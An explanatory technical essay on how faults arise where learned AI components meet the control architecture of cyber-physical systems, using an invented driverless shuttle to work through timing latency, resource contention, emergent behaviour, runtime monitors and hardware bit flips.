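# Faults that arise where AI functions meet the control architecture of cyber-physical systems

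## What can go wrong where an AI function meets a control system

A cyber-physical system is a machine or installation in which computers sense a physical process and act on it in a continuing loop. Examples include driverless cars, drones, factory robots and power plants. Engineers used to build the computing part almost entirely from rules they could write down. Many systems now also contain an AI function, a component whose behaviour comes from training data, such as a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images. The control architecture consists of the sensors, computers, networks, controllers, monitors, actuators and human operators around the AI function that turn its output into motion.

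A control system that uses an AI function can do harm even when every component does what its builders intended. The people who train a network make assumptions about which images it will get and when, while the people who design the brakes make assumptions about the network. It may be that nobody has checked whether these assumptions are compatible.

### The loop and the learned part

Bulusu (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of how cyber-physical systems withstand faults, describes the loop with three equations:

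$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k), \qquad y_k = h(x_k, v_k), \qquad u_k = \pi(\hat{x}_k, r_k)$$

Here $x_k$ is the true physical state at step $k$, for instance a vehicle's position and speed. The command $u_k$ and outside disturbances $w_k$, such as wind, determine the next state. Sensors produce a measurement $y_k$, which contains noise $v_k$. An estimator computes $\hat{x}_k$, a best guess at the state, from the measurements, and the control rule $\pi$ picks the next command from that guess and a target $r_k$. Because the control rule has no access to $x_k$ itself, even a perfect rule will issue the wrong command if the estimate is wrong, and that command will change the state that the sensors measure next.

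An AI function can take over the estimating, as an object detector does, or it can replace the policy $\pi$. Engineers often train a replacement policy with reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error against a reward. A conventional controller comes with a model of the physical process and often with a proof of stability, meaning that errors die out or stay within bounds. Such a proof holds only under certain conditions. Bulusu describes a controller that is provably stable at its assumed sampling rate, but the proof no longer applies once an operating-system task overruns and pushes the delay past the limit.

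Even stating the conditions is harder with a learned component. In *Autonomics*, a call for a common engineering foundation for autonomous systems, Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019) compare two ways to stop a vehicle. An engineer can easily implement a rule that applies the brakes when the vehicle senses a stationary obstacle and the stopping distance falls below a set limit. For a network trained on good and bad examples of collision avoidance, they find it unclear how to specify what the component must do, either before or after it is built. Without that specification, the designers of neighbouring components have little to rely on.

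### A driverless shuttle

A small driverless shuttle, with invented but plausible numbers, makes these couplings easier to follow. It travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h).

| Part | Job | Runs every | Distance covered meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | takes images of the road | 33 ms | 0.5 m |
| Neural object detector | finds people and vehicles in each image | 33 ms | 0.5 m |
| Tracker | joins detections into positions and speeds | 50 ms | 0.75 m |
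| Planner | chooses path and speed | 100 ms | 1.5 m |
| Brake controller | turns the chosen speed into brake pressure | 10 ms | 0.15 m |

A runtime monitor compares the planner's path with the obstacles reported by the tracker and can command the brake controller to stop the shuttle. A remote assistant, a person in an office, receives the camera images and answers the planner's queries when the shuttle is stuck, but does not drive it.

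### Fault, error, failure

The usual definitions of failure, error and fault come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which a system stops delivering correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the actual or judged cause of an error. Other fields use the words differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows an ISO vocabulary in which the error comes first and the fault is its manifestation in the software. The 2004 definitions suit a chain of components better because one component's failure can be a fault for the next.

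Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb and walks at 1.5 m/s towards the shuttle's path. The detector places her correctly in every frame. The tracker runs every 50 ms and calculates her speed by dividing the distance between her latest position and the one it used in its previous run by 50 ms. But frames arrive every 33 ms, so the tracker gets either one or two new frames between runs, and the distance reflects 33 or 66 ms of walking. Her calculated speed therefore jumps between about 1.0 and 2.0 m/s, although the average is correct. The planner reads only every second result, and the 100 ms between its readings is almost exactly three frame intervals. As a result, it receives 1.0 m/s for about 1.6 seconds and then 2.0 m/s for about 1.7 seconds.

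Suppose the speed estimate starts reading low when she is 3 m from the path and the shuttle is 37.5 m from where she will cross. She will reach the path in 2 seconds and the shuttle will get there in 2.5, so it should brake immediately. But at the estimated 1.0 m/s she would need 3 seconds, so the planner does not brake. Her position keeps updating correctly, which reduces the error in her predicted arrival time, and after about a second the planner detects the conflict. By then the shuttle has only 22.5 m left, and it needs 28 m to stop when braking at 4 m/s².

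The fault is the fixed 50 ms in the tracker's arithmetic, the error is the wrong speed, and the failure is the late braking. On an empty road, the same fault would have no effect. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant until it causes an error, and stress that many errors never become failures. This is one reason such faults can go undetected through a long test programme.

Identifying the component at fault is harder. Graebener, Incer and Murray (2025), in *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give each component a contract that states what it assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. A contract has three verdicts: FAIL if the assumptions hold but the guarantee does not, ACTIVE if both hold, and IDLE if the assumptions do not hold. Only FAIL makes a component faulty. When the shuttle hits the pedestrian, the detector's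 verdict is ACTIVE. If the tracker's contract assumes detections exactly 50 ms apart and the planner's assumes accurate speeds, both verdicts are IDLE, so no component is faulty. Combining the contracts on paper should expose the mismatch if someone wrote down the 50 ms assumption, but Graebener and colleagues acknowledge that real specifications may be incomplete.

Faults are even harder to identify in learned components. In ordinary software a wrong output indicates a bug, but *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) points out that a misclassification does not necessarily indicate one, since no network guarantees perfect accuracy. Humbatova, Jahangirova, Bavota and colleagues observe in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019) that a network can also misbehave when its code has no bugs, because its training set is unrepresentative.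 *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a study of the car industry's functional safety standard, argued that only the causes of failure differ. Whatever went wrong in training, the failure is an incorrect output for some input, as with any program. That seems right for a detector on a test bench, but it leaves out correct outputs that arrive at the wrong time or that the next component misinterprets.

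### The boundary argument

*Increasingly-Autonomous CPS* (Hugues and Cancila, 2022), a position paper, sorts emergent behaviour by whether it starts inside a cyber-physical system, inside an AI system, or at the boundary between the two. Researchers have studied the first two kinds. Hugues and Cancila consider the boundary the source of many emergent behaviours, but as far as they know, researchers have studied it less. AI and control engineering are separate communities, with their own methods and their own ways of assessing safety. The paper also argues that existing safety standards rest on premises that no longer hold.

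An AI function and the platform it runs on can disrupt each other. In the slides for their talk, Hugues and Cancila list ways the platform can disrupt the AI function. Missed deadlines and jitter (variation in the timing of repeated outputs) can violate the assumptions behind a learned controller, and a shortage of memory, bandwidth or battery can stop a function. An AI function's varying demand for computing, in turn, disrupts the rest of the system.

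Their paper illustrates this with a mobile robot developed at CEA. The robot has to carry an object to a particular person, whom it must recognise, without a stored map. Exploring an unknown building takes a lot of processing and energy. The navigation software may drain the battery before the delivery, or it may overload the processor so that other tasks miss their deadlines and several subsystems compute wrong results. These failures can occur even if each team has tested its own software successfully.

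These are scenarios. Hugues and Cancila took no measurements on the robot and did not count incidents, so they give no figure to support the "many" in their claim. Bulusu provides some support, having reviewed nearly two decades of research and concluded that the root cause of many failures is an unforeseen interaction between the assumptions of control engineers, embedded-software engineers and security researchers, but that survey gives no count either. The boundary argument is probably best treated as a well-motivated guess about where to look for faults.

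### Three Mile Island

Hugues and Cancila give a historical example that involves no AI. In March 1979, a minor accident in the secondary cooling circuit of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, triggered an automatic safety response. By their account, one valve that should have been open was closed after maintenance work. A second, the pilot-operated relief valve, received the command to close but stayed open. The control panel displayed the command, "close the valve", but not the valve's actual position. The operators relied on this display and made the wrong decisions.

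The same design mistake is easy to make in the shuttle. If the brake controller reports the deceleration it has commanded, say 4 m/s², instead of a measured one, then on an icy road the planner will base its next path on braking that is not happening.

The findings of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island make it hard to accept Hugues and Cancila's description of the accident as the product of events "never even imagined". Relief valves had stuck open nine times before at plants with reactors from the same manufacturer, which did not inform its customers. One such incident had happened at Three Mile Island a year earlier, and the misleading indicator light was installed in response. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at the manufacturer warned that operators needed more precise instructions, but the warning did not reach the control room. The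 commission thought that heeding it could have prevented the accident. The valve was also outside the plant's quality assurance programme, because nobody had classified it as "safety-related".

### What "emergent" means

Calling the accident emergent needs some defence if people had foreseen so much of it. Hugues and Cancila take the term from Harel and colleagues, who use it for behaviour that appears in operation or simulation but was not in the original specification. Their example is a factory delivery vehicle that repeats its route so precisely that it wears out the floor. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the owners may add a requirement to vary the route or find a use for the regularity, so emergence in this sense can be good or bad.

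This definition requires a specification to compare against, and Harel and colleagues explain how difficult it is to write one for a learned component. Read literally, the definition makes almost everything a trained detector does emergent, including finding pedestrians. *AI-Driven Problem Solving for Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2026) defines emergent responses as those that nobody explicitly programmed and that arise when components interact under unforeseen conditions. This more recent definition has a similar weakness, because nobody explicitly programs any output of a neural network, so only the part about interaction distinguishes emergent responses from others.

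The computer scientist John Rushby of SRI International is more sceptical. In his lecture slides *On Emergent Misbehavior*, he suspects that the term is "more glitter than substance" here. Traffic jams look emergent until the model of a single car includes the rule that a fast car stuck behind a slow one must brake. "Emergent" therefore describes the state of a theory, and it stops applying once the theory improves. He attributes all emergent misbehaviour to ignorance, and gives two ways in which verified components can still fail together.

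One is the unanticipated requirement. Engineers verify properties P, Q and R, and the system fails because of a property S that nobody thought of. The worn factory floor belongs here. The other is the unanticipated interaction, which Rushby writes as

$$A \parallel B \vdash P, \qquad A \parallel C \vdash Q, \qquad \text{but} \quad A \parallel B \parallel C \nvdash P.$$

Two sets of components that share a part can each work separately but interfere when they run together. In the shuttle, the camera and detector work with both the tracker and the brake controller. Tracked distances are accurate until hard braking makes the shuttle's nose dip. Suppose the camera sits 2 m above the road and the software estimates distance from where a pedestrian's feet touch the ground in the image. A one-degree dip then makes a pedestrian 30 m away appear to be 41 m away, even though the brakes and detector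 are working correctly.

Rushby proposes eliminating many such interactions by strict partitioning, which prevents one program from writing into another's memory or taking over its processor. He concedes that partitioning leaves pathways through the physical plant, such as the one between Concorde's tyres and fuel tanks. The dipping camera is another.

The word "emergent" adds very little to "integration error" when the fault is an unanticipated interaction. Each such interaction amounts to a guarantee that did not cover an assumption, and Avižienis and colleagues already allow for systems that fail because the specification was inadequate. They also criticize "purportedly 'new' concepts" for things that already have names. The word is more useful for unanticipated requirements. Rushby cites an observation by Black and Koopman that "collision" might appear in the top safety goal of a driverless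 car but has no meaning for its brake, steering or acceleration components. An engineer could check every interface between those components and never come across the property that matters. "Emergent" is a reasonable label for harm that can only be described at the level of the whole system. Such harm may still have been foreseeable, and Three Mile Island is a good reason not to assume otherwise.

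### Counting blocks and connections

Learned controllers may add to the interactions from which faults arise. *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2025) compares the structure of eight systems, including an adaptive cruise control, a wind turbine and a chemical reactor. Each system has one version with a conventional controller and another with a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning. Both versions are modelled in Simulink, a tool in which engineers draw a control system as blocks joined by signal lines. Yusuf and Gaaloul excluded blocks that only display or format signals, then counted the remaining blocks and their connections. They report that the learned versions had on average 25.7% more core functional blocks and 20.5% more connections.

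The size of the increase depends on the averaging method. The mean number of core blocks rises 21%, from 116.5 to 141.5, and the mean number of connections rises 14%, from 274.25 to 312. The published percentages match a different calculation, which divides each system's change by the midpoint of its two versions and then averages the eight results. With only eight systems, the variation between them matters more than either average. The steam condenser model grew from 35 core blocks to 89. The lane-keeping model shrank from 219 to 86, and its connections fell from 546 to 189. The chemical reactor model also shrank. The lane-keeping and chemical reactor models had both used model predictive control, which repeatedly simulates the near future to choose a command, but so had three of the models that grew.

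Yusuf and Gaaloul treat higher counts as a sign of likely instability and error, which their data do not establish because they did not count the faults in the sixteen models. They separately ran falsification tests on three of the systems. Some of the extra blocks may have little to do with control, since Simulink models for reinforcement learning usually include blocks that calculate the reward and end a training episode. An extra connection can also make a system safer. At Three Mile Island, a wire from the valve itself to the control panel would have removed a fault.

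A block diagram also omits some of the most important couplings. The shuttle's seven parts, including the monitor and the remote assistant, form 21 possible pairs, and a diagram of its signals would connect nine of them. The other twelve include the brakes and the camera, which are coupled through the suspension.

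## Late outputs and shared computing resources

A block diagram also leaves out how components depend on each other's timing. The line from the shuttle's detector to its tracker shows that positions pass between them, but not how old those positions are. At 15 m/s, a distance that was exact when the camera took its image is 1.5 m too long a tenth of a second later. The shuttle can therefore brake too late even if every detection is correct for its image.

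Attackers already exploit delays in control systems. According to *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in robots and vehicles, delaying messages can destabilise a networked control system even when every sensor value is correct. An overloaded computer can cause similar delays without an attack.

### Adding up the waits

End-to-end latency is the time from a physical event to the actuator's response to it. Data age is the time from a measurement to the output that depends on it. Jitter is the variation in either of these from one output to the next. Worst-case execution time is the longest time a task can need on given hardware. A task's response time is the time from when it is due to start until it finishes, including any time when other tasks are using the processor.

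In *Modeling and Scheduling of Fusion Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Sobhani and Kim (2025) model how tasks in driving software pass data to each other. Each task writes its output to a buffer that holds one value, which each new output overwrites. The next task reads whatever the buffer holds when it starts. This keeps a slow task from blocking the others, but a new value may sit in the buffer for almost a full period of the task that reads it.

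The longest possible latency follows from this. Suppose timers start the tasks, the timers are not synchronised, and task $i$ runs every $T_i$ and has a response time of at most $R_i$. In the worst case, the event happens just after the first task has taken its reading. Almost $T_1$ then passes before the next reading, and another $R_1$ before the output appears. If the second task has just read its buffer at that moment, the output waits for almost $T_2$, and the second task then takes up to $R_2$. The same bad luck can strike at every later task, so for a chain of $n$ tasks

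$$L \le \sum_{i=1}^{n} (T_i + R_i).$$

In the shuttle, the detector starts whenever a frame arrives, so the camera and detector share one wait of 33 ms. With plausible response times, the sum looks like this:

| Task | Longest wait | Response time | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 33 ms | 30 ms | 63 ms |
| Tracker | 50 ms | 20 ms | 133 ms |
| Planner | 100 ms | 60 ms | 293 ms |
| Brake controller | 10 ms | 2 ms | 305 ms |

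The response times alone add up to 112 ms, or 1.7 m of travel, but the bound is 305 ms, or 4.6 m. The other 193 ms is waiting, which can occur even when no task is slow. If the timers drift freely, the average wait is half the maximum and the average latency is about 209 ms, so most events in a test drive will have latencies well below the bound.

The table also shows that halving the detector's response time saves only 15 ms, whereas starting the tracker when new detections arrive, instead of on a timer, removes a wait of up to 50 ms. Software tools can do this arithmetic if engineers have described the architecture in a suitable notation.

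Engineers can also put the tasks on a common clock and choose their starting times. If the tracker always takes 20 ms and the planner starts 21 ms after the tracker starts, the planner reads a result that is 1 ms old. But if the tracker once takes 22 ms, the planner reads the previous result, which is 51 ms old. Sobhani and Kim compute fixed schedules of this kind with integer linear programming, an optimisation method. Their calculation needs the worst-case execution time of every task, which is hard to establish for an AI function on a shared computer.

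### How much delay a control loop tolerates

Only some control loops can tolerate a delay of 305 ms. A lane-keeping controller measures how far the vehicle is from the centre of the lane and steers it back. If the correction comes late, the vehicle may already be crossing the centre, and the steering then pushes it further out on the other side.

Control engineers use two quantities to work out when this happens. At the crossover frequency $\omega_c$, a swaying motion produces a correction that is exactly as large as the sway itself. The phase margin $\varphi_m$ is the extra lag at that frequency that would make the correction reinforce the sway instead of opposing it. A delay of $\tau$ leaves the size of the correction unchanged and adds a lag of $\omega_c \tau$. The loop reaches the edge of instability when this lag uses up the phase margin, which gives the delay margin:

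$$\tau_{\max} = \frac{\varphi_m}{\omega_c}$$

A loop with a phase margin of 45 degrees (0.785 radians) and a crossover frequency of 5 radians per second tolerates a delay of about 157 ms. If the shuttle's lane keeping had these values and ran through a chain with the timings in the table, an engineer who counted 112 ms of delay would consider it stable, but the average latency of 209 ms would exceed the limit.

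A controller with a lower crossover frequency of 2 radians per second would tolerate a delay of 393 ms at the same phase margin, but it would correct errors more slowly. The formula assumes a linear loop with a single crossover frequency and a constant delay. A varying delay can destabilise some loops even if it never exceeds $\tau_{\max}$, so jitter needs separate analysis.

### Driving with injected delay

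Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, tested how much delay a learned driver can tolerate. In the CARLA driving simulator, they used a neural network that turns images from one camera directly into steering, throttle and brake commands. They held back each new command for a set time and kept the previous one in force.

The simulated car drove four routes in two towns, only one of which had appeared in the network's original training. It drove each route at three levels of traffic, from empty streets to a target of 20 vehicles and 40 pedestrians, which gave 12 runs for each combination of delay and network version. The four versions differed in how Weng and Yun had adapted them and in whether they received full-size or reduced images.

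With delays of up to 100 ms, every version completed at least 11 of its 12 runs, and collisions occurred in at most three. At 200 ms, no version completed more than one run, and collisions occurred in at least ten.

Weng and Yun put the "cliff" at a delay of around 150 ms, though their detailed results make its position less certain. At 150 ms, a full-resolution version still completed 11 of 12 runs, but it had collisions in seven of them and crossed lane markings an average of 66.5 times per run, compared with 9.8 times at 100 ms. Much of this deterioration would not be visible from completion rates alone.

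For delays of 100 ms and above, Weng and Yun also lengthened the interval between commands to match the delay. At the 200 ms setting, the car received five new commands per second instead of 20. Almost 200 ms could then pass between an event and the next control step, and another 200 ms before the resulting command took effect. The collapse may therefore have come from old information, infrequent commands or both.

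Twelve simulated runs per setting are enough to show a change this large, but not to locate a threshold precisely. The threshold presumably also depends on the network, the vehicle and its speed. The similar figure of 157 ms in the lane-keeping example is a coincidence, since it was calculated from an invented phase margin and crossover frequency, and Weng and Yun measured neither for their network.

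### Competition for processors, memory and power

In practice, response times depend on what else the computer is doing and, with AI functions, on the scene, although the latency bound treats them as fixed. Yano and Azumi (2026) observe in *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* that execution time varies strongly with the number of objects, the density of laser measurements and the complexity of the surroundings.

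A network that receives images of a fixed size may do much the same arithmetic for each one, but the steps that follow often require more computation when the image contains more people. If the tracker compares every detection with every object it is already tracking, ten people require 100 comparisons and 40 people require 1,600.

The extra work can starve tasks that have nothing to do with detection. Suppose the last step of the shuttle's detector shares a processor core with the planner and has priority over it. On a quiet street this step takes 10 ms per frame, and the planner needs 40 ms of computing time. The planner's response time $R$ is then the smallest solution of

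$$R = 40 + \left\lceil \frac{R}{33} \right\rceil \times 10,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up and give the number of frames that can interrupt the planner. The solution is 60 ms, the value in the table. In a crowded square, the detector's last step takes 20 ms instead of 10, and the solution becomes 120 ms.

The planner's work has not changed, but it may no longer finish within its 100 ms period. If the scheduler skips the run that should have started in the meantime, the planner starts only every 200 ms. Its longest wait then grows by 100 ms and its response time by 60 ms. Even without counting the slower detector, this raises the shuttle's latency bound to 465 ms, or 7 m of travel, and the shuttle reacts most slowly where it could hit the most people.

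Moving the planner to another core removes this conflict, but cores also share memory. *Timing-aware analysis of shared cache interference for non-preemptive scheduling* (2024) deals with the last-level cache, a fast memory that several cores often share. Tasks on different cores compete for space in it, so each may have to fetch data from slower memory more often than it would if it ran alone. A worst-case execution time measured on an otherwise idle computer does not include any resulting delay.

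Graphics processors shorten a neural network's average response time but make individual response times less predictable, especially when several networks share one processor (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026, *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*). The designers of this hardware and its software aim for good average performance, but a control loop also depends on the worst-case response time.

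The platform can also disrupt the AI function. Nesti and colleagues trained a small network to balance a pendulum in a simulation where it issued a new command every 4 ms. If a shortage of processing power stretched that interval to 8 ms, the pendulum would move roughly twice as far between commands as it did in training. The network receives only angles and angular velocities, so it has no direct information about the longer interval.

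Shortages of computing resources can also make perception less accurate. In *From Timing Variations to Performance Degradation*, Li, Liu and colleagues analysed nine systems for simultaneous localisation and mapping, which let a robot build a map while working out its own position on it. They report that variations in execution time, caused by limited computing resources or competing programs, can significantly affect the accuracy of the results, which include the robot's estimated position.

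Hugues and Cancila describe a delivery robot whose navigation software may use up the battery or overload the processor. The robot's software has two main blocks. The lower block builds a graph of the free space around the robot from sensor data and handles safety-related commands, all without AI. The upper block contains the learned decision-making. This division makes the safety-related software easier to check, but does not by itself guarantee it a share of processor time or energy.

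Hugues and Cancila expect such conflicts to become more likely as separate teams add more autonomous subsystems, such as one that recognises the recipient. A team that optimises its own subsystem after installation may also disrupt the others. Hugues and Cancila recommend software that needs fewer resources, and ways to detect and control overload. The mechanism is the same as in the planner example, except that the battery is also a shared resource.

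### Data from different moments

Many systems combine data from several sensors, and the data may describe different moments. Sobhani and Kim define time disparity as the gap between the oldest and the newest sensor data that contribute to one actuator output. Suppose the shuttle also had a lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and that the lidar delivered ten scans per second while the camera delivered 30 images.

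The size of the gap depends partly on what starts the task that combines the data. Sobhani and Kim distinguish three arrangements, all of which occur in Autoware, an open-source driving system:

| What starts the task | Runs per second in the shuttle | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A timer | whatever the timer dictates | may combine a new image with an old scan |
| New data from every sensor | 10 | images have to wait for the next scan |
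| New data from any sensor | about 40 | more computing, and most runs reuse an old scan |

If a scan is 100 ms older than the image, the shuttle has moved 1.5 m between the two measurements. A parked car will seem to be at two distances, and the tracker may record two cars. Software can correct for the shuttle's motion, but a cyclist crossing at 6 m/s has also moved 0.6 m in that time, and correcting for this requires an estimate of the cyclist's speed.

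Any such correction relies on accurate timestamps. If the clocks of two computers differ by 50 ms, or if the software records when a scan arrived instead of when the lidar made it, the corrected distance can be wrong by 0.75 m or more. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in robots and other embodied AI, that synchronised messages may be well formed but inconsistent in time. Checking each message's format and range would not detect this inconsistency.

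Fail-safes can miss late data for a similar reason. Many systems have a watchdog, a timer that triggers a safe reaction if messages stop arriving. Suppose the shuttle's brake controller has a watchdog that requires a plan every 100 ms. A planner that uses positions 300 ms old can still deliver a plan every 100 ms, so the watchdog does not trigger. Checking the age of the position measurements would catch the problem, provided every component passes on the original timestamp.

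Some evidence suggests that this happens in real systems. *An Empirical Study of Performance Interference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) investigated the physical effects of timing delays on multicore platforms, because earlier research had mostly measured how long the delays could become. Feng and colleagues cite this study as showing that small delays in perception, planning or control can cause deviations without activating fail-safe mechanisms.

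*What Breaks Embodied AI Security* describes an attack called Chronos, in which unprivileged tasks caused drones and autonomous vehicles to lose control without exploiting any software vulnerability. The attack was deliberate, but ordinary programs also cause the kind of timing interference it relied on. Neither survey's summary gives the length of the delays, so this evidence is stronger support for the existence of the problem than for any particular safety limit.

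### Six timing requirements

Yano and Azumi list six timing requirements and argue that a driving system must meet all of them at once. Applied to the shuttle, they would look roughly like this:

| Requirement | Example in the shuttle |
|---|---|
| Limited end-to-end latency | Braking begins within a set time after a pedestrian steps out |
| Tasks finish by their deadlines | The planner finishes within 100 ms |
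| Fresh and matching data | The image and the lidar scan come from nearly the same moment |
| Limits expressed as probabilities | The planner overruns no more than once in a given number of hours |
| A fail-safe that can always run | An emergency stop gets processor time during an overload |
| Early detection of missed deadlines | A monitor detects a likely overrun before the 100 ms are up |

Measures that help meet one requirement can make another harder to meet. Waiting for the next lidar scan reduces the time disparity but can add 100 ms to the latency. Running the tracker more often gives the planner fresher data but may leave the planner less processor time. A core reserved for the emergency stop is unavailable to the planner, even in a crowded square.

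Researchers have methods for each requirement, but Yano and Azumi find that most of this work treats the requirements separately. Researchers have analyzed only a few pairs together, such as time disparity and end-to-end latency. The methods also tend to assume that engineers know the worst-case execution times fairly well, and they often leave out graphics processors and memory.

In Autoware, the scheduler handles individual callbacks, which are short pieces of code triggered by a timer or an incoming message, but the time limit that protects a pedestrian applies to a whole chain of callbacks. One typical configuration has a 20 ms deadline for finding the vehicle's position, a 100 ms timer for detecting objects and a 30 ms timer for control, so even a complete list of callback deadlines would not directly give the braking delay.

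The software also often violates the assumptions of the analysis. Most models assume that a task publishes its output when it finishes, but ROS 2, the robot software framework on which Autoware runs, lets a task publish at any point during its execution. ROS 2 also has its own scheduler on top of the operating system's, and an analysis has to account for both. Yano and Azumi therefore want engineers to restructure the software while theorists improve the models. Their paper surveys open problems and does not test a combined solution.

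### Remedies and their costs

A guaranteed upper limit on execution time may be far too pessimistic. Engineers can instead use a probabilistic limit, which gives the probability that a task will exceed a given time, and match that probability to the failure rate they are prepared to accept. The shuttle's detector runs about 109,000 times per hour. If one run in a million exceeds 30 ms, an overrun will occur about once every nine hours. If one in a billion does, the interval will be about 9,200 hours.

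These averages can mislead because overruns tend to cluster. A detector may never overrun on empty roads but overrun repeatedly in a crowded market square. Yano and Azumi argue for explicitly calculating the part of the workload that depends on the scene, using quantities such as the number of objects, and using probabilities only for the remaining variation. They describe developing such a model as an open problem. Even a good model would allow some overruns, so the vehicle still needs a way to handle them.

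A monitor can try to predict an overrun by comparing a task's progress with intermediate time limits. If the planner normally completes half its work in 30 ms and has not done so after 70 ms, it will probably miss its 100 ms deadline. Setting the limit too late leaves too little time to react safely, but setting it too early triggers unnecessary fallback manoeuvres, which carry their own risks. The fallback must also have computing time available when the normal software is overloaded. Autoware therefore keeps copies of some components for an emergency stop on both the main computer and a second one.

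Another option is to give the AI function less work. Weng and Yun let their network switch between full-size images and images scaled to three quarters of the width and height, which have about 56% as many pixels. They assigned a delay of 50 ms to the smaller images and 100 ms to the full-size ones.

With small images throughout, the car ran 42 red lights in 12 runs because the lights were harder to recognise. With large images throughout, it ran 14. When the network switched to large images within 5 m of a traffic light, the car ran 15 red lights and had no collisions, while each fixed image size had a collision in at least one run. The improvement depends on knowing where the lights are. The simulator supplied their locations, but a real vehicle would need an accurate map or another reliable trigger.

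None of these measures stops a misbehaving AI function from disturbing the software around it. Nesti and colleagues isolate the neural network with a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into separate virtual machines. The hypervisor creates two domains on a single chip. A "rich" domain runs the network under Linux, and a "safe" domain contains the sensor and motor connections needed for safety, a simple controller and a runtime monitor. Each domain has its own processor cores and memory, and the hypervisor can also partition the cache and reserve memory bandwidth. If the monitor detects a dangerous system state or a late output from the network, it switches control to the simple controller.

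Nesti and colleagues first tried this on a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright, using a network with only 769 parameters. Over 10,000 measurements, the complete exchange between the domains, including the network's calculation, took between 0.29 and 3.98 ms. Every exchange finished within the 4 ms control period, but the slowest had only 0.024 ms to spare. Other exchanges could take longer than any of those measured, so the protection depends on the monitor detecting a missing output.

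The monitor also checks whether the simple controller could still recover the pendulum. It combines the angles and angular velocities into a state vector $x$ and computes the index $x^T P x$, where the matrix $P$ describes the region from which recovery is possible. The simple controller takes over when the index reaches 1 and hands control back when it falls below 0.1.

A full guarantee would require the monitor to predict the next state, because one bad command could carry the pendulum out of the recoverable region before the next check. Nesti and colleagues left this prediction out, partly because time and computing resources were too tight. The omission weakened the safeguard, though they report that the problem never occurred in their tests.

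Their other test used a small rover in a corridor, with a control period of 100 ms. More than 99% of 10,000 round trips between the domains took 10 µs or less, which is negligible compared with the control period. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one period. When the experimenters doubled the network's speed commands to imitate an attack, the safe domain limited the speed near the walls.

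These results support isolating safety functions, but none of the reported tests triggered the safety mechanisms with a late output. They used a push, a box and excessive speed commands. The networks were also small and ran on ordinary processor cores. Larger vision networks usually need an accelerator. Nesti and colleagues name accelerators as a major source of unpredictable delay but leave their use to future work. Three of the seven authors declare ties to the company that supplies the hypervisor.

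The separation also had practical drawbacks. The rover's safe domain needed two of the four cores, while the pendulum's needed one. The developers had to divide the network and USB ports between the domains, and they needed several attempts to get the two communicating properly. They did not measure the additional power consumption. Fixed partitions can also waste capacity, since an overloaded planner cannot use an idle core that belongs to the safe domain.

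## Hardware faults inside the computer that runs the model

Separate domains keep an overloaded network from delaying the brakes, but they do not help if the processor calculates incorrectly. A particle strike or a drop in voltage can flip a bit. Manufacturing defects and wear can make a circuit give wrong results whenever a program uses it. Some of these errors have no effect, and the hardware detects others. The rest produce wrong values with no error signal, which is called silent data corruption. A fault in the computer can change the command a machine receives, while a fault in a motor or joint changes how the machine carries it out.

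### One flipped bit

Neural networks often use 32-bit floating-point numbers. One bit stores the sign $s$, eight store the exponent $e$, and 23 store the fraction $f$, which is at least 0 and less than 1. For ordinary numbers, the value is

$$v = (-1)^s \times (1 + f) \times 2^{\,e-127}$$

Suppose the shuttle's software calculates that a pedestrian is 34 m ahead. Since $34 = 1.0625 \times 2^5$, the computer stores $e = 132$ and $f = 0.0625$. The effect of a flip depends on the bit:

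| Flipped bit | New distance | Between 1 and 100 m? |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 34.000004 m | yes |
| Highest fraction bit | 50 m | yes |
| Lowest exponent bit | 68 m | yes |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 6 × 10²⁰ m | no |
| Highest exponent bit | 10⁻³⁷ m | no |
| Sign bit | −34 m | no |

If the software rejects distances outside 1 to 100 m, it catches the absurd values, but 25 of the 32 possible bit flips pass the check. Eighteen of these change the distance by half a metre or less. Another two make the pedestrian seem closer, which could cause unnecessary braking. The other five make her seem 1 to 34 m farther away than she is.

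Those five are the dangerous ones. The shuttle needs 28 m to stop, so it has to start braking within the next 6 m. If the stored distance is 50 m instead of 34 m, the planner calculates that braking can wait another 22 m. A comparison with the previous distance would catch this error, because nobody moves 16 m between two images. But most numbers in a network are intermediate values with no physical meaning, and engineers have no comparable rule for checking them.

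### From a layer to the brakes

How long an error lasts depends on where it occurs. A bit flip in a memory cell that holds one of the network's weights affects every image until the software reloads that weight, while a flip during a single multiplication affects one value for one image. Many memories use error-correcting codes, which store extra bits and can repair a flipped bit, but arithmetic circuits often lack this protection.

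Suppose an arithmetic unit produces one wrong value in an early layer of the shuttle's detector. Each neuron in the next layer that uses this value multiplies it by a weight and adds the result to other products, so one error can become many. Later steps may remove these errors. A common step replaces negative numbers with zero, which erases the error in any number that stays negative. At the end, the detector compares a score with a threshold, and if the threshold is 0.5, it still detects a pedestrian whose score is 0.91 instead of 0.93.

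Normalisation, which subtracts the mean from a group of values and divides by their standard deviation, can make an error worse. It turns the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 into −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If a flipped exponent bit changes the 4 to 1,024, the results are −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73. The next layer can then barely distinguish the three values that were correct.

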